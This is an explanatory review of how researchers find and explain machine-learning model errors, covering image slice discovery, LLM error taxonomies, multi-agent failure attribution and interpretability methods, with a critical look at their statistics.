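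The 15 participants were computing students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each examined 12 groups, and three people saw each group. For each group, they saw 20 photos with the failures outlined in red, along with the model's accuracy on those photos and on all photos of the object. They had also seen 40 random photos of the object. They then wrote one description of where the model did worse, marked the photos that fitted it, and rated how hard the task was. This produced 180 descriptions.

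To check a description, the researchers had CLIP rank the test photos of the object by how well they matched it. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that really did match, without knowing which program had produced the group or how the model had done on the photos. Then they calculated a performance gap:

gap = accuracy on typical photos of the object − accuracy on photos that match the description

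They counted a description as correct if the model's recognition rate was more than 20 percentage points lower on matching photos than on typical ones. The model recognised the giraffe in 98% of typical giraffe photos, for example, so "giraffes with zebras" would be correct only if the model recognised the giraffe in fewer than 78% of photos matching that description. They excluded 44 descriptions because the search found fewer than 15 matching photos for each, which left 136 to test.

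Of these, 70 (51%) were correct. The figure was 35% for descriptions of random failures, 49% for PlaneSpot's groups and 73% for Domino's. Domino's lead over random failures is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but PlaneSpot's could easily be (p = 0.38). So Domino probably helped, though more than a quarter of the conclusions people drew from its groups were still wrong. PlaneSpot had found more of the planted weaknesses than Domino, but people drew correct conclusions from its groups less often.

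The groups from both programs looked convincing. Participants found them easier to describe than random failures, and on average about 13 of the 20 photos matched the description, compared with about 9 for random failures. But the number of matching photos was almost unrelated to whether the description was correct. Its correlation with the performance gap was 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When at least 15 of the 20 photos matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for the two programs. With about 85 descriptions, the true correlation could be as high as roughly 0.3, but even then the number of matches would be a poor guide to whether the description of a single group was correct.

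People also disagreed about what they saw. All three viewers gave the same description for only 25% of the programs' groups, such as one that everybody described as broccoli on pizza. For 30%, all three descriptions were different. The count favored agreement, because two descriptions counted as the same if either of two annotators thought they were. Different descriptions of a group can both be correct, since the model may be weak both on silhouetted giraffes and on giraffes at dusk. But a developer working alone would have only one description, and no sign that a colleague might have decided to repair something else.

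### How a neat group can mislead

Slice discovery programs look for failures, so they can select the failures from an ordinary group and omit its successes. Plumb and colleagues had already described this problem. If image-recognition software recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people, the discovery program can return only the other 10%, making it look as if the software never recognises such zebras.

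The invented figures below show why the viewer can't notice this. Suppose a model recognises 83% of all giraffes, and a program returns one group of giraffes with people and another of giraffes behind fences:

| | Giraffes with people | Giraffes behind fences |
|---|---|---|
| Photos in the whole test set | 100 | 40 |
| Failures among them | 17 | 17 |
| True accuracy | 83% | 57.5% |
| Failures among the 20 photos shown | 17 | 17 |
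| Accuracy on the photos shown | 15% | 15% |

Both groups show 17 failures in 20 photos, and every photo fits its group's description. But the model has no special trouble with people. The true gap is 0 for the first group and 25.5 points for the second. That difference comes entirely from the photos the viewer doesn't see, 80 in the first group and 20 in the second, so studying the 20 visible photos more closely won't reveal it. A common kind of photo is even more likely to produce a convincing group, because it supplies more failures to fill one.

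Domino's formula can strongly favor failures. Johnson and colleagues ran it with γ set to 10. If 80% of the images in a cluster are failures, a failure scores (0.8 / 0.2)^10, or about a million, times as high as a success with the same content. Differences in content can also change the score by large factors, so some successes are still included, but they are hardly a fair sample.

Johnson and colleagues say this selection probably explains why neat groups misled people, but they did not test it separately. They could have tested it by showing some participants a random sample of all the photos that matched a description. Several participants asked for something similar. One wanted to retrieve other photos while writing a description, to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was".

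### How far to trust the 51%

The exact percentage depends heavily on how the researchers collected their photos. CLIP tends to return clear, typical views. The model recognised the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photos closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli photos. Suppose the model recognised 60% of the photos that CLIP found for "broccoli with other food". The description would count as correct because 60% is 28 points lower than the result for the typical photos, even though it is 2 points higher than the result for all broccoli photos.

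Johnson and colleagues compared the matching photos with typical photos because the same kind of search finds both, and both samples are probably too easy in the same way. They also tried comparing the same matching photos with all photos of the object. In another version, they kept this comparison but had CLIP look for photos that fitted "giraffe and zebra" better than they fitted "giraffe". This search found more photos that really matched, but they seemed to be harder.

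| Descriptions counted as correct | Compared with typical photos | Compared with all photos | Changed search, compared with all photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random failures | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

Domino ranks first and random failures last in every column, and neatness did not predict correctness under any of the three methods. These results are more reliable than any single percentage. The 20-point threshold also adds some noise, because a description with a true gap of exactly 20 points would pass about half the time.

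The experiment had no control group that wrote descriptions without seeing failures. Objects in crowded scenes are often hard to recognise, so someone who guessed "broccoli with other food" might be right fairly often. We therefore can't tell how much of the 35% for random failures came from looking at them.

The study was also small. Fifteen people wrote all 180 descriptions, so the descriptions are not fully independent. The participants were students looking at giraffes and skis, and a radiologist looking at X-rays might do better. ResNet-18 was already an old design in 2023, and current models probably fail on different photos. The 44 descriptions that the researchers couldn't test may well have concerned rarer situations, where people could be better or worse at drawing the right conclusion.

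### Gathering every example that fits

The obvious remedy is to collect everything that matches a description, including the cases the model got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a program that does this for text. In the paper's example, a developer notices that a filter for toxic comments has flagged several harmless ones about Muslims. Searching for "muslim" or "islam" would miss comments that only mention Saudi Arabia or Turkey. SemSlicer instead has a language model answer a question like "Is the text related to Muslims?" for every comment in the dataset. The developer can then calculate the filter's failure rate on the comments that got a yes.

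Yang and colleagues estimate that this costs between $0.26 and $9.56 for one slice of a 6,000-comment dataset, compared with $432 for paid human readers. They tested it on 26 slices whose members were already known. Its best version had an average F1 score of 75.9%. (F1 combines the share of matching texts that the program finds with the share of its finds that really match, and 100% is perfect.)

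That was accurate enough for most of the conclusions. With the known members, the tested software did significantly worse on seven of the 26 slices. SemSlicer's versions showed the same seven weaknesses and one false one, on comments about gay people in a test of hate-speech detection. The software was right on 70.6% of the true slice, close to its average of 69.4%, but on only 63.8% of the comments SemSlicer had gathered. Mistakes about which texts belong to a slice can thus make software appear to have a weakness it doesn't have.

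SemSlicer needs a person to supply the idea for a group. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model instead, and applies the method to software that finds objects in photos. The language model proposes descriptions such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A second model, which handles images and text, then scores how well each object fits the description, whether or not the software found it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a high failure rate in a group need not mean a systematic failure, so they also require failures to become more common as objects fit the description better.

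This requirement is sensible, but their main version of it is weak. They sort the objects by fit, calculate the trend within a window that slides along the list, and keep the description if the steepest trend in any window exceeds a limit. A window may contain as few as five objects, and with enough small windows, one can easily show a steep trend by chance. They also tried a stricter version, which requires a strong and statistically significant correlation.

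People can also do the checking during the search. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, 2023) describes AdaVision, in which a user writes a description, the program fetches matching photos from a huge web collection, and the user marks the ones the software got wrong. The software failed two to three times as often on groups found this way as on groups from automatic clustering. However, each round of the search moves towards photos that fail, so a fair estimate of the failure rate needs photos that the search did not select. *VISLIX* (2025), a later tool for object detection, also lets users search for groups with ordinary-language queries.

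### Many slices, some of them false

Gathering every matching example solves the problem of the missing successes, but a program that tries thousands of descriptions can still find many that look important by chance. Suppose every photo has ten attributes, such as lighting and background, with five possible values each. There are then 16,175 possible descriptions that specify one, two or three attributes. Even if none of the attributes affected the software, about 800 descriptions would look important if each had a 5% chance of doing so by accident.

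Small slices are the most likely to have a high failure rate by chance. If software gets 20% of photos wrong at random, a slice of ten photos has a 3.3% chance of containing at least five failures. Among 1,000 such slices, about 33 would have a failure rate of 50% or more. In a slice of 100 photos, a rate that high would practically never happen by chance.

Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) search in this way in *HiBug2*. Their program labels all the photos and then checks each combination of labels that at least ten photos share. It drops a combination if the software does better on it than on the simpler combinations it came from. A combination with a meaningless extra label will often pass this test. They report about 500 error slices for CLIP. Some of these are surely real, but we can't tell how many from the count alone. They also predicted weak slices that their test photos did not cover, and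 found that accuracy fell by up to 64.6% on them. This is better evidence, although 64.6% is only the worst case.

Work on tabular data gives a clearer idea of how many slices pass a second test. In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) searched one part of each dataset for groups of records on which a model did badly, then tested those groups on another part, correcting for the number of tests. They took the five worst groups from a basic search for each combination of five datasets and two common performance measures, and only 5 of these 50 groups passed.

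Many of the 50 groups were barely larger than the minimum of 20 records, so some may have been real weaknesses with too few records for the test to confirm. When Siegl and colleagues made the search favour larger groups with a better mix of outcomes, many more passed, including 77 of the top 100 in one census dataset. However, none of the 41 groups in the smallest dataset, which had 690 records, passed on the same measure.

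Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, developed a similar check, JANUS, and tried it on questions answered by the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. They start with a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long, and split the questions into a search set and a held-out set. In the search set, they compare the failure rates of questions with and without each property. They also shuffle the yes/no labels among the questions to create decoys, which are fake properties unrelated to the failures.

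The decoys show how large a difference chance can produce. Suppose 6 of 10 real properties exceed some threshold, and 8 of 200 decoys do too. The estimated share of false results among the six is

10 × (8 / 200) / 6 ≈ 0.07

JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at 10% or less. A property that passes must then show, in the held-out set, a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction.

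Repantis and colleagues first tried a task in which some questions were built to be harder, requiring three table lookups instead of one. Haiku failed on 65% of the three-lookup questions and 7.5% of the others, and JANUS confirmed the difference. JANUS confirmed nothing on samples from two public benchmarks, but an ordinary search program found a group of questions in one of them with a 93% failure rate.

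A separate run on that benchmark, LongBench v2, shows how such findings can disappear when tested on held-out questions. In the search set, 20 of 34 properties had a difference of at least 10 points, but if the search used half of the sample's 115 questions, a property with no effect would reach 10 points about 45% of the time. Only one property, with a difference of 36 points, did better than nearly all the decoys, and its difference in the held-out set was 5 points.

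This caution also makes JANUS miss real differences. In simulations with samples of the same size, it confirmed a real difference of 10 points less than 4% of the time. It detected a difference in 80% of the simulations only when the difference reached about 36 to 47 points. The lack of findings on the two benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that Haiku has no systematic flaws there, and a larger sample is the only good way to find moderate ones.

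Studies of image recognition often report instead how well a program recovers slices that people already know about. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) gives more weight to how well a slice holds together than to how badly the software does on it, although Johnson and colleagues had found that neatness did not predict correctness. Zhang and colleagues report a score of 0.73 on precision at ten, against 0.63 for earlier methods. *CB-SLICE* (2026) defines this measure as the share of the top ten photos in the best-matching discovered group that belong to a known slice, so a program that returns one perfect group and 19 meaningless ones gets full marks.

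The test data can also make false slices seem rare. Plumb and colleagues did count false groups in an experiment with artificial images, and found only 2% for PlaneSpot and 7% for Domino. But the software in that experiment was about 99% accurate outside the planted weaknesses, so there were hardly any stray failures to group. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark had none, because experts defined the slices and the team then replaced every failure outside them with the correct answer. Real software makes many scattered errors, which a program can wrongly group as a pattern.

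## Sorting the errors of language models and agents into categories

To categorize errors in text, researchers usually read the errors and name the categories themselves, or have a language model do both. The result is a list of failure modes with a percentage beside each, which can mislead in several ways. Two annotators may put the same error in different categories. They may also agree on a category that describes the error without explaining it. Even if the category names a real cause, removing that cause may not lower the failure rate, because the system may then fail for another reason.

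### Errudite and the wrong name

In 2019, researchers usually read a small sample of errors and tallied the apparent causes. Wu and colleagues built Errudite to replace this method. The user defines a category in a simple query language, and the program finds every example that fits, including those the model got right. The user can then write a rule that removes the supposed cause from all these examples at once.

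The error-analysis tool Errudite was demonstrated on BiDAF, a 2016 model that answers a question by picking a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. When asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, BiDAF picked John Debney, who had arranged the theme in 1996, instead of Murray Gold. It seems that BiDAF correctly identified that the answer should be a person, but the presence of another person's name led to the wrong choice. Four of the ten specialists who tried Errudite had independently suspected that BiDAF made this kind of mistake.

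Wu and colleagues concluded that BiDAF did not do much worse when the paragraph contained a rival answer of the same type as the correct one. BiDAF was exactly right on 80% of the questions whose answer was a name, date or similar item, and on 79% of those whose paragraph also contained a rival. A search had found 192 wrong answers of the right type, or 5.7% of all BiDAF's errors, which looks like evidence that rivals distracted it, but the specialists who had believed this dropped or revised the idea.

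This comparison is weaker than it looks because the second group is part of the first. If half of the paragraphs had a rival, BiDAF would score 81% on the other half, and rivals would hardly matter. If 90% had one, it would score 89% on the rest, ten points higher than on paragraphs with a rival. Comparing paragraphs with and without a rival would have shown how much rivals matter.

The rewriting rule tested the cause more directly by replacing BiDAF's wrong answer in the paragraph with the symbol "#". BiDAF then answered correctly in 91 of the 192 cases. In 56 it chose a different wrong answer, almost always another rival. In the other 45 it still chose the same spot, which now held only the "#", so something other than the name must have led it there. The 91 repaired cases make up about 2.7% of all BiDAF's errors, and even they are not conclusive, because removing a wrong answer pushes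 a model towards its second choice, whatever led it to the first.

Errudite also showed that people can apply the same category name to very different sets of errors. Earlier researchers had sorted 50 BiDAF errors by hand, and Wu and colleagues asked the ten specialists to recreate two of the categories as exact queries. One was "imprecise answer boundaries", for answers that include a few words too many or too few. The specialists were confident they had captured it, rating their accuracy at 4.8 out of 5 on average, but their queries covered anywhere from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. One specialist allowed up to two extra or missing tokens on each side, while another required a certain amount of overlap with the right answer.

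A sample of 50 errors also makes each category's share uncertain. If 10 of the 50 belong to a category, the 95% confidence interval for its share of all errors is 10% to 34%.

### Seventeen categories for 83 models

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model both to read wrong answers and to sort the errors in them. The ErrorMap method first gives the model a question, a wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. The model lists what a correct solution needs, checks the wrong answer against that list, and identifies the first major error. It then gives that error a short label, such as "incomplete solution set".

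Next, the sorting model reads the labels in batches of up to 500. It proposes categories from the first batch, revises them as it reads more, and finally assigns every label to a category. It can split each category further in the same way.

ErrorAtlas is the result of applying this to 83 models and 35 datasets. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues sampled roughly 7,000 failures, about a tenth of the total, and arrived at 17 categories. The largest was "missing required element", with 15.6% of the errors, followed by misread instructions (11.5%) and faulty logic (9.1%). They consider omissions a common weakness that researchers have neglected.

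Two of their examples of incomplete answers show how much such a category can cover. A Gemini model, asked to find all positive whole numbers whose cubes add up to 2001, found 10, 10 and 1 and wrote out all three possible orders, but put only one in its final answer. GPT-4o, asked what the drug Tasmar contains, named the active ingredient and explained what it does, but left out the 13 inactive ingredients in the reference answer. A developer could hardly fix both errors in the same way. Gemini left out part of a solution it had already found, whereas many people would have been happy with GPT-4o's answer, so the fault there may lie partly in the question.

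The evidence that the sorting is accurate comes mostly from another language model, which accepted 89% of the explanations in ErrorAtlas. For each error, it also chose between the assigned category and one selected at random from the 16 others, and it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. Most of those 16 alternatives are easy to reject, however. A judge that always rejected the easy ones, but guessed when the alternative was one of two or three similar categories, would also score about 92%.

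Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also reworded the instructions for the first stage and compared 100 of the resulting labels by hand. In 75 cases, the labels differed only in detail or specificity. In the other 25, they identified different errors. Both labels may be defensible, since an answer can contain several errors, but then the percentage for each category depends partly on how the instructions are worded.

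For one benchmark, ErrorMap's percentages were close to those from an earlier human analysis. This supports the totals but doesn't show agreement on individual errors, since two annotators can each label 40% of the errors "reasoning" without choosing the same ones.

All these figures are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often a model fails. One of the paper's comparisons avoids this problem by counting the errors that two versions of Gemini 1.5 made on the same benchmark. The stronger version made clearly fewer computation errors. But Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did not try to fix any category of error, so we don't know whether acting on ErrorAtlas would improve a model.

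### A program that searches for failures

ErrorMap sorts existing failures, while *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that writes new questions to find more. The program starts with benchmark questions that a model got wrong. A second language model then writes a question on a topic the search has not covered or makes a small change to an earlier question, such as swapping a name. This second model can search the web and run code to work out the correct answer.

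To decide which earlier question to build on, ProbeLLM gives each one a score:

score = failures / tries + β √(ln(all tries) / tries)

The first part of the score is higher for questions whose variants have often made the model fail. The second part is higher for questions the program has rarely tried, and β sets its weight. Suppose β is 1 and the program has made 12 tries. Ten were on one question and produced six failures, and two were on another and produced one failure. The scores are 1.10 and 1.61, so the program tries the second question next, even though its failure rate is lower.

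ProbeLLM tests a model on 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks, then groups the failures. GPT-5.2 describes what went wrong in each failure, and the program turns each question and its description into a vector and looks for dense clusters. Huang and colleagues report the share of failures that fitted no cluster for five models, and it ranged from 32% to 51%. A language model names each cluster based on a few typical failures and some from the cluster's edge, each paired with a similar question that the tested model got right. Including successes is a clear improvement on most slice discovery, where people see mainly failures.

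Five annotators were each shown four failures from one cluster and one from another. They picked out the odd one 93% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, so people can see what the failures in a cluster have in common. But in the experiment with giraffes and broccoli, neat groups were no more likely to reveal a real weakness than untidy ones.

### Do more clusters mean more kinds of weakness?

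Across 12 models, the number of clusters rose with the error rate (correlation 0.864). Huang and colleagues infer that models with more errors tend to have more diverse weaknesses, and that the number of clusters reflects this "rather than an artifact of the discovery process".

There is a simpler explanation. Every model faced 500 questions, so a model with a higher error rate gave the program more failures to sort. Their figures for four of the models allow a rough check:

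| Model | Failures in 500 questions | Clusters | Clusters per 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 209 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 293 | 11 | 3.8 |
| Ministral 14B | 325 | 18 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 400 | 19 | 4.8 |

Llama had nearly twice as many clusters as DeepSeek, but it also had nearly twice as many failures. The clusters were about the same size for all four models, with 11 to 14 failures on average. If the clusters were a fixed set of weaknesses, extra failures should mostly have made them larger. The program may instead tend to produce clusters of a certain size, partly because it limits how many variants of each question it writes.

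Another experiment changed the model that wrote the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31% of the questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and those failures formed six clusters. It failed 56% of the questions written by Llama 3.3, and those failures formed 11. Gemini was the same in both runs, so the difference came from the questions. But the number of clusters doesn't always follow the number of failures. GPT-5.2's failures formed ten clusters with either question writer, although its error rate was 32% with one and 46% with the other. When GPT-5.2 wrote the questions itself, it failed 29% of them, and those failures formed five clusters.

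It still seems likely that weaker models have more kinds of weakness, but the correlation can't show that. A fairer test would draw the same number of failures from each model, perhaps 150, and cluster only those.

Huang and colleagues also retrained two models on a mixture of the failures and correctly answered questions. The models then did better on the kind of question they had failed, and no worse on general benchmarks. This shows that the failures are useful training material, but it doesn't test the clusters. Testing them would require training a model on one cluster and checking whether its failure rate fell more than those of the other clusters.

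### Adding and removing a suspected cause

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) tests whether its error categories cause the errors. A language model reads the wrong answers to a group of similar questions and proposes five failure modes. The program then adds these modes to questions the tested model had solved, removes them from questions it had failed, and recalculates the correct answers where necessary. Because a question can contain several modes at once, the program measures the effect of each mode in every combination with the others and takes a weighted average, called the Shapley value.

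In one group of school maths problems, the failure mode "area calculation" had the largest effect, at 0.37 on a scale where 1 would mean that it alone decided every answer. This is better evidence of a cause than a count of errors, but adding an area calculation also makes a problem longer. Adding an equally long step of another kind would show whether the area calculation itself caused the errors.

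The ranking of failure modes was also unstable. Yang repeated the analysis on small subsamples and found mostly the same modes, but often in a different order. Even with 40 questions, the agreement between rankings averaged only 0.33 to 0.44 across the six groups, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Such a list could help a developer decide what to investigate, but it is a weak basis for deciding what to repair first.

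### Fourteen ways for a team of agents to fail

Some systems divide a task among several agents, such as a planner, a programmer and a tester. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied why such teams often do little better than a single agent. They used 150 transcripts to develop MAST, a list of 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. The modes include repeating a step, ignoring another agent's input and stopping too early.

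The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters a great deal here. Cemri and colleagues had a language model label more than 1,600 transcripts, and its labels matched those of people 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77, according to Buteau, in *multi agent systems fail like organizations*. If both figures describe the same decisions, chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, probably because most modes are absent from most transcripts. (A blog post by Meiklejohn (2026), *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, wrongly says that human experts annotated every transcript.)

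Good agreement means that people can recognise "task derailment", but not that they know why it happened. *LumiMAS* (2025), a system for monitoring teams of agents, links this failure mode to hallucination, tampering with an agent's memory, and malicious instructions in the user's prompt or in outside material. Each of these causes needs a different defence.

Which failure modes occur also depends on how the team works. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three of MAST's 14 modes, including step repetition and loss of conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own private record of the task, but other failures appear that MAST doesn't include. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to a different kind of agent and compares successful runs with failed ones. The comparison is essential because agents may often repeat a step and still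 finish the task.

Cemri and colleagues tried some repairs. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) recounts that an early version of their study found that clearer roles and better coordination were not enough on their own. Adding a check of whether the result met the overall goal improved results by 15.6%, according to Meiklejohn. This is good evidence that the repair works but weaker evidence about what caused the failures, because a final check can catch mistakes of every kind, whatever their cause.

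They also made a broader claim, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, that better base models won't be enough to remove all these failures and that how the team is organised matters. Sorting transcripts can't establish this. They used models including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so someone could now test the claim by running the same teams with a current model and counting the failures that remain.

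### Which agent, and at which step?

A failure mode applies to a whole run, but a developer usually needs to know where the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 teams of agents. Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made its decisive error.

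The definition of that error is an intervention. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake at step *t* is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step *t* corrected) = 0

Earlier steps stay as they were, and later ones change "to ensure correctness". If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts.

Taken literally, this definition can label a harmless mistake as the decisive error. Suppose an agent looking for the cheapest gym misspells a street name at step 2, the search engine corrects it, and another agent misreads a price at step 9. If someone corrects the spelling and also makes every later step correct, the run succeeds, so the misspelling counts as the decisive error. The experts probably did not apply the definition this way, because they looked for the most serious mistakes. But they relied on their judgement and did not rerun the teams with the step corrected.

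That judgement was difficult. The work took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations. They discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed. This probably removed some careless mistakes, but agreement after discussion does not show that three people would independently blame the same step.

Language models did much worse. Zhang and colleagues had them read the whole transcript at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly choose the half that contained the error. The best results were 53.5% accuracy in naming the responsible agent and 14.2% in naming the step. On Magentic-One, a carefully designed team of five agents, the best method found the right step only 8.8% of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can name the right agent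 but the wrong step, because an agent may act many times. The 53.5% may therefore include cases where the model blamed the right agent for the wrong reason.

The models in that test included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, and current ones may well do better, but the problem remains. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several judge models the same answers and definitions of failure, and they still disagreed about the details of what had gone wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against blaming the last visible error. One agent may make a bad plan, a second may follow it sensibly, and a third may run the test that exposes the problem. The transcript then shows the error at the third agent's step, although that agent did nothing wrong.

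Resampling could check such an attribution without relying on anyone's judgement. A developer could restart the team 20 times just before the suspected step and 20 times just after a corrected version of it, without changing any later steps. If the team succeeds in 2 of the first 20 runs and 15 of the second 20, the step mattered a lot. If it succeeds in 9 and 11, the original failure was largely bad luck, and the correction would do little to prevent another failure.

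## Tracing a single answer through a model's internals

A transcript records what a model wrote, but not the computation that produced it. Interpretability researchers study that computation by measuring the numbers inside a model and changing some of them. They can now explain some individual answers in great detail, but they often can't tell whether the same explanation would hold if someone asked the question differently.

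### The model that put 9.11 above 9.8

In 2024, people noticed that several language models answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.8. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024), of the nonprofit research lab Transluce, used this error in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to demonstrate their tool *Monitor*. The tool shows which of a model's neurons are unusually active and groups them by topic. A neuron is a small unit in a model, and its activation is the number it computes for a given input. While Llama compared the two numbers, neurons associated with Bible verses and with dates, including the September 11 attacks, were active. When the researchers switched these neurons off, Llama answered that 9.8 was larger.

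The link is plausible, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 and 11 September comes after 8 September. Intervening on the neurons gives better evidence than observing their activity alone, because it shows that they contributed to the wrong answer. But if Llama gets decimals wrong because it treats them as verses or dates, it should also rank 8.12 above 8.7 and 3.25 above 3.4.

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, tried both pairs on the same Llama model, in a format that had always produced the 9.11 error, and it got them right. It did make the error with 10.9 and 10.11, so the fame of one date can't be the whole cause either. Sandoval also mentions a proposal by Levy and Geva that models represent a number as a string of digits rather than as a value. That could lead a model to treat "11" as larger than "8", but it doesn't explain why Llama compared 8.12 and 8.7 correctly.

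Sandoval's main finding is that the error depends on the format of the prompt. With the same numbers, Llama was wrong every time when the question came between "Q:" and "A:", and right every time when it came before "Answer:". Sandoval then recorded the model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier word, in the format that worked. Copying the patterns from one of the model's 32 layers into the failing format corrected the answer, and copying in the other direction caused the error.

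This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The main figures come from 1,000 runs of one question at temperature 0, which is close to counting one run 1,000 times. Only two of the five number pairs produced the error, and the repair worked on one of those two, although the text reports success on 80% of the pairs. An appendix gives the "Q:" and "A:" format as the example that works. Another appendix lists error rates such as 85% and 25% for models that supposedly ran ten times each, but ten runs can only produce multiples of 10%.

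Sandoval also tried to fix the error by adjusting eight neurons, but this didn't work. That result doesn't refute Transluce's explanation, because Sandoval chose the neurons for being more active in a failing prompt than in a working one, not for any link to dates or the Bible.

### Scoring the parts of an input

A more common way to explain an answer is to score how much each feature of the input, such as a word or the brightness of a photo, contributed to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are two widely used methods. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using such scores to predict what the model will do with other inputs can fail badly.

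Their theorem shows that a scoring method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing when people use it to infer how a model behaves, for example how its output would change if the input changed slightly. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and a baseline, such as its average output. It is linear if, whenever one model's output is the sum of two others', that model's scores are the sums of theirs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions. The theorem applies to any "moderately rich" class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

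An invented example with a single feature shows how this can happen. Two programs look for stop signs, and their confidence depends only on how bright the photo is:

| Brightness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Program B | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Both programs miss a sign in a photo with brightness 2. The scores must add up to 0.40 − 0.70, and brightness is the only feature, so both programs give it a score of −0.30. Someone who reads this as "the photo was too dark" will expect a slightly brighter photo to help. That photo would raise program A's confidence to 0.90 but lower program B's to 0.30.

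The score correctly compares this photo with the average one, but it doesn't contain the information needed to predict the model's output for the next photo. Under the theorem, scores can still be a reasonable guide for a model as well-behaved as program A, but we can't tell from the scores alone which kind of model we have. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once someone has stated exactly what they want to know, running the model repeatedly can work better than many of the complex methods, and here one run on a brighter photo would be enough.

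*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) later proved, with a computer-checked proof, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features tend to occur together, as snow and dim light do. Two equally accurate programs may rely on different features, one mostly on snow and the other mostly on the light. A faithful ranking has to change when developers replace one program with the other. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them, and a ranking that leaves the two features tied is incomplete. An engineer who finds "snow" at the top of the list for one version of the software should therefore not assume that it will be at the top for the next.

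### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph tries to show the steps between the input and the answer, which scores for the input leave out. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin".

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network to imitate the parts of the model that contain the neurons. Its units, confusingly also called features, are mostly inactive, and each tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.

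The researchers then run the model on the prompt and record its attention patterns. They combine these fixed patterns with the new features and add correction terms for the imitation's errors. The result gives exactly the same output as the original model on this one prompt.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the researchers can calculate the direct influence of one feature on another by multiplication and addition. They do this for every pair of active features, and draw the features as points and the influences as arrows. They discard the points and arrows that contribute least to the answer, then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them. In the Dallas example, an arrow leads from "Dallas" to "Texas", and the "Texas" features combine with others for "capital" to produce "Austin". Another path goes directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

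The graph is still a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it by intervening in that model. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the published examples are successes, and that even these show only a small part of what the model was doing. They make claims about specific examples, not about how the model works in general. The method limits them to such claims because a different prompt has different attention patterns, active features and corrections, so it needs its own graph.

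The quarter of graphs that are readable is probably not a random sample. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 errors come from a simple association between two words, and the graph is readable for 20 of them. The other 70 errors have more complicated causes, and only five of their graphs are readable. Simple associations then account for 80% of the 25 explained errors, but only 30% of all errors. Even if all 25 explanations were correct, anyone relying on them would greatly overestimate how many of the model's errors come from simple associations.

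### Would other neurons have done as well?

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines what remains unknown after a successful intervention of this kind. It starts from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which the model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Goodfire used an attribution graph to find a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons. When it removed them, the model answered "Simba" instead, and the probability of "Scar" fell to 24%. When it removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was still 91%.

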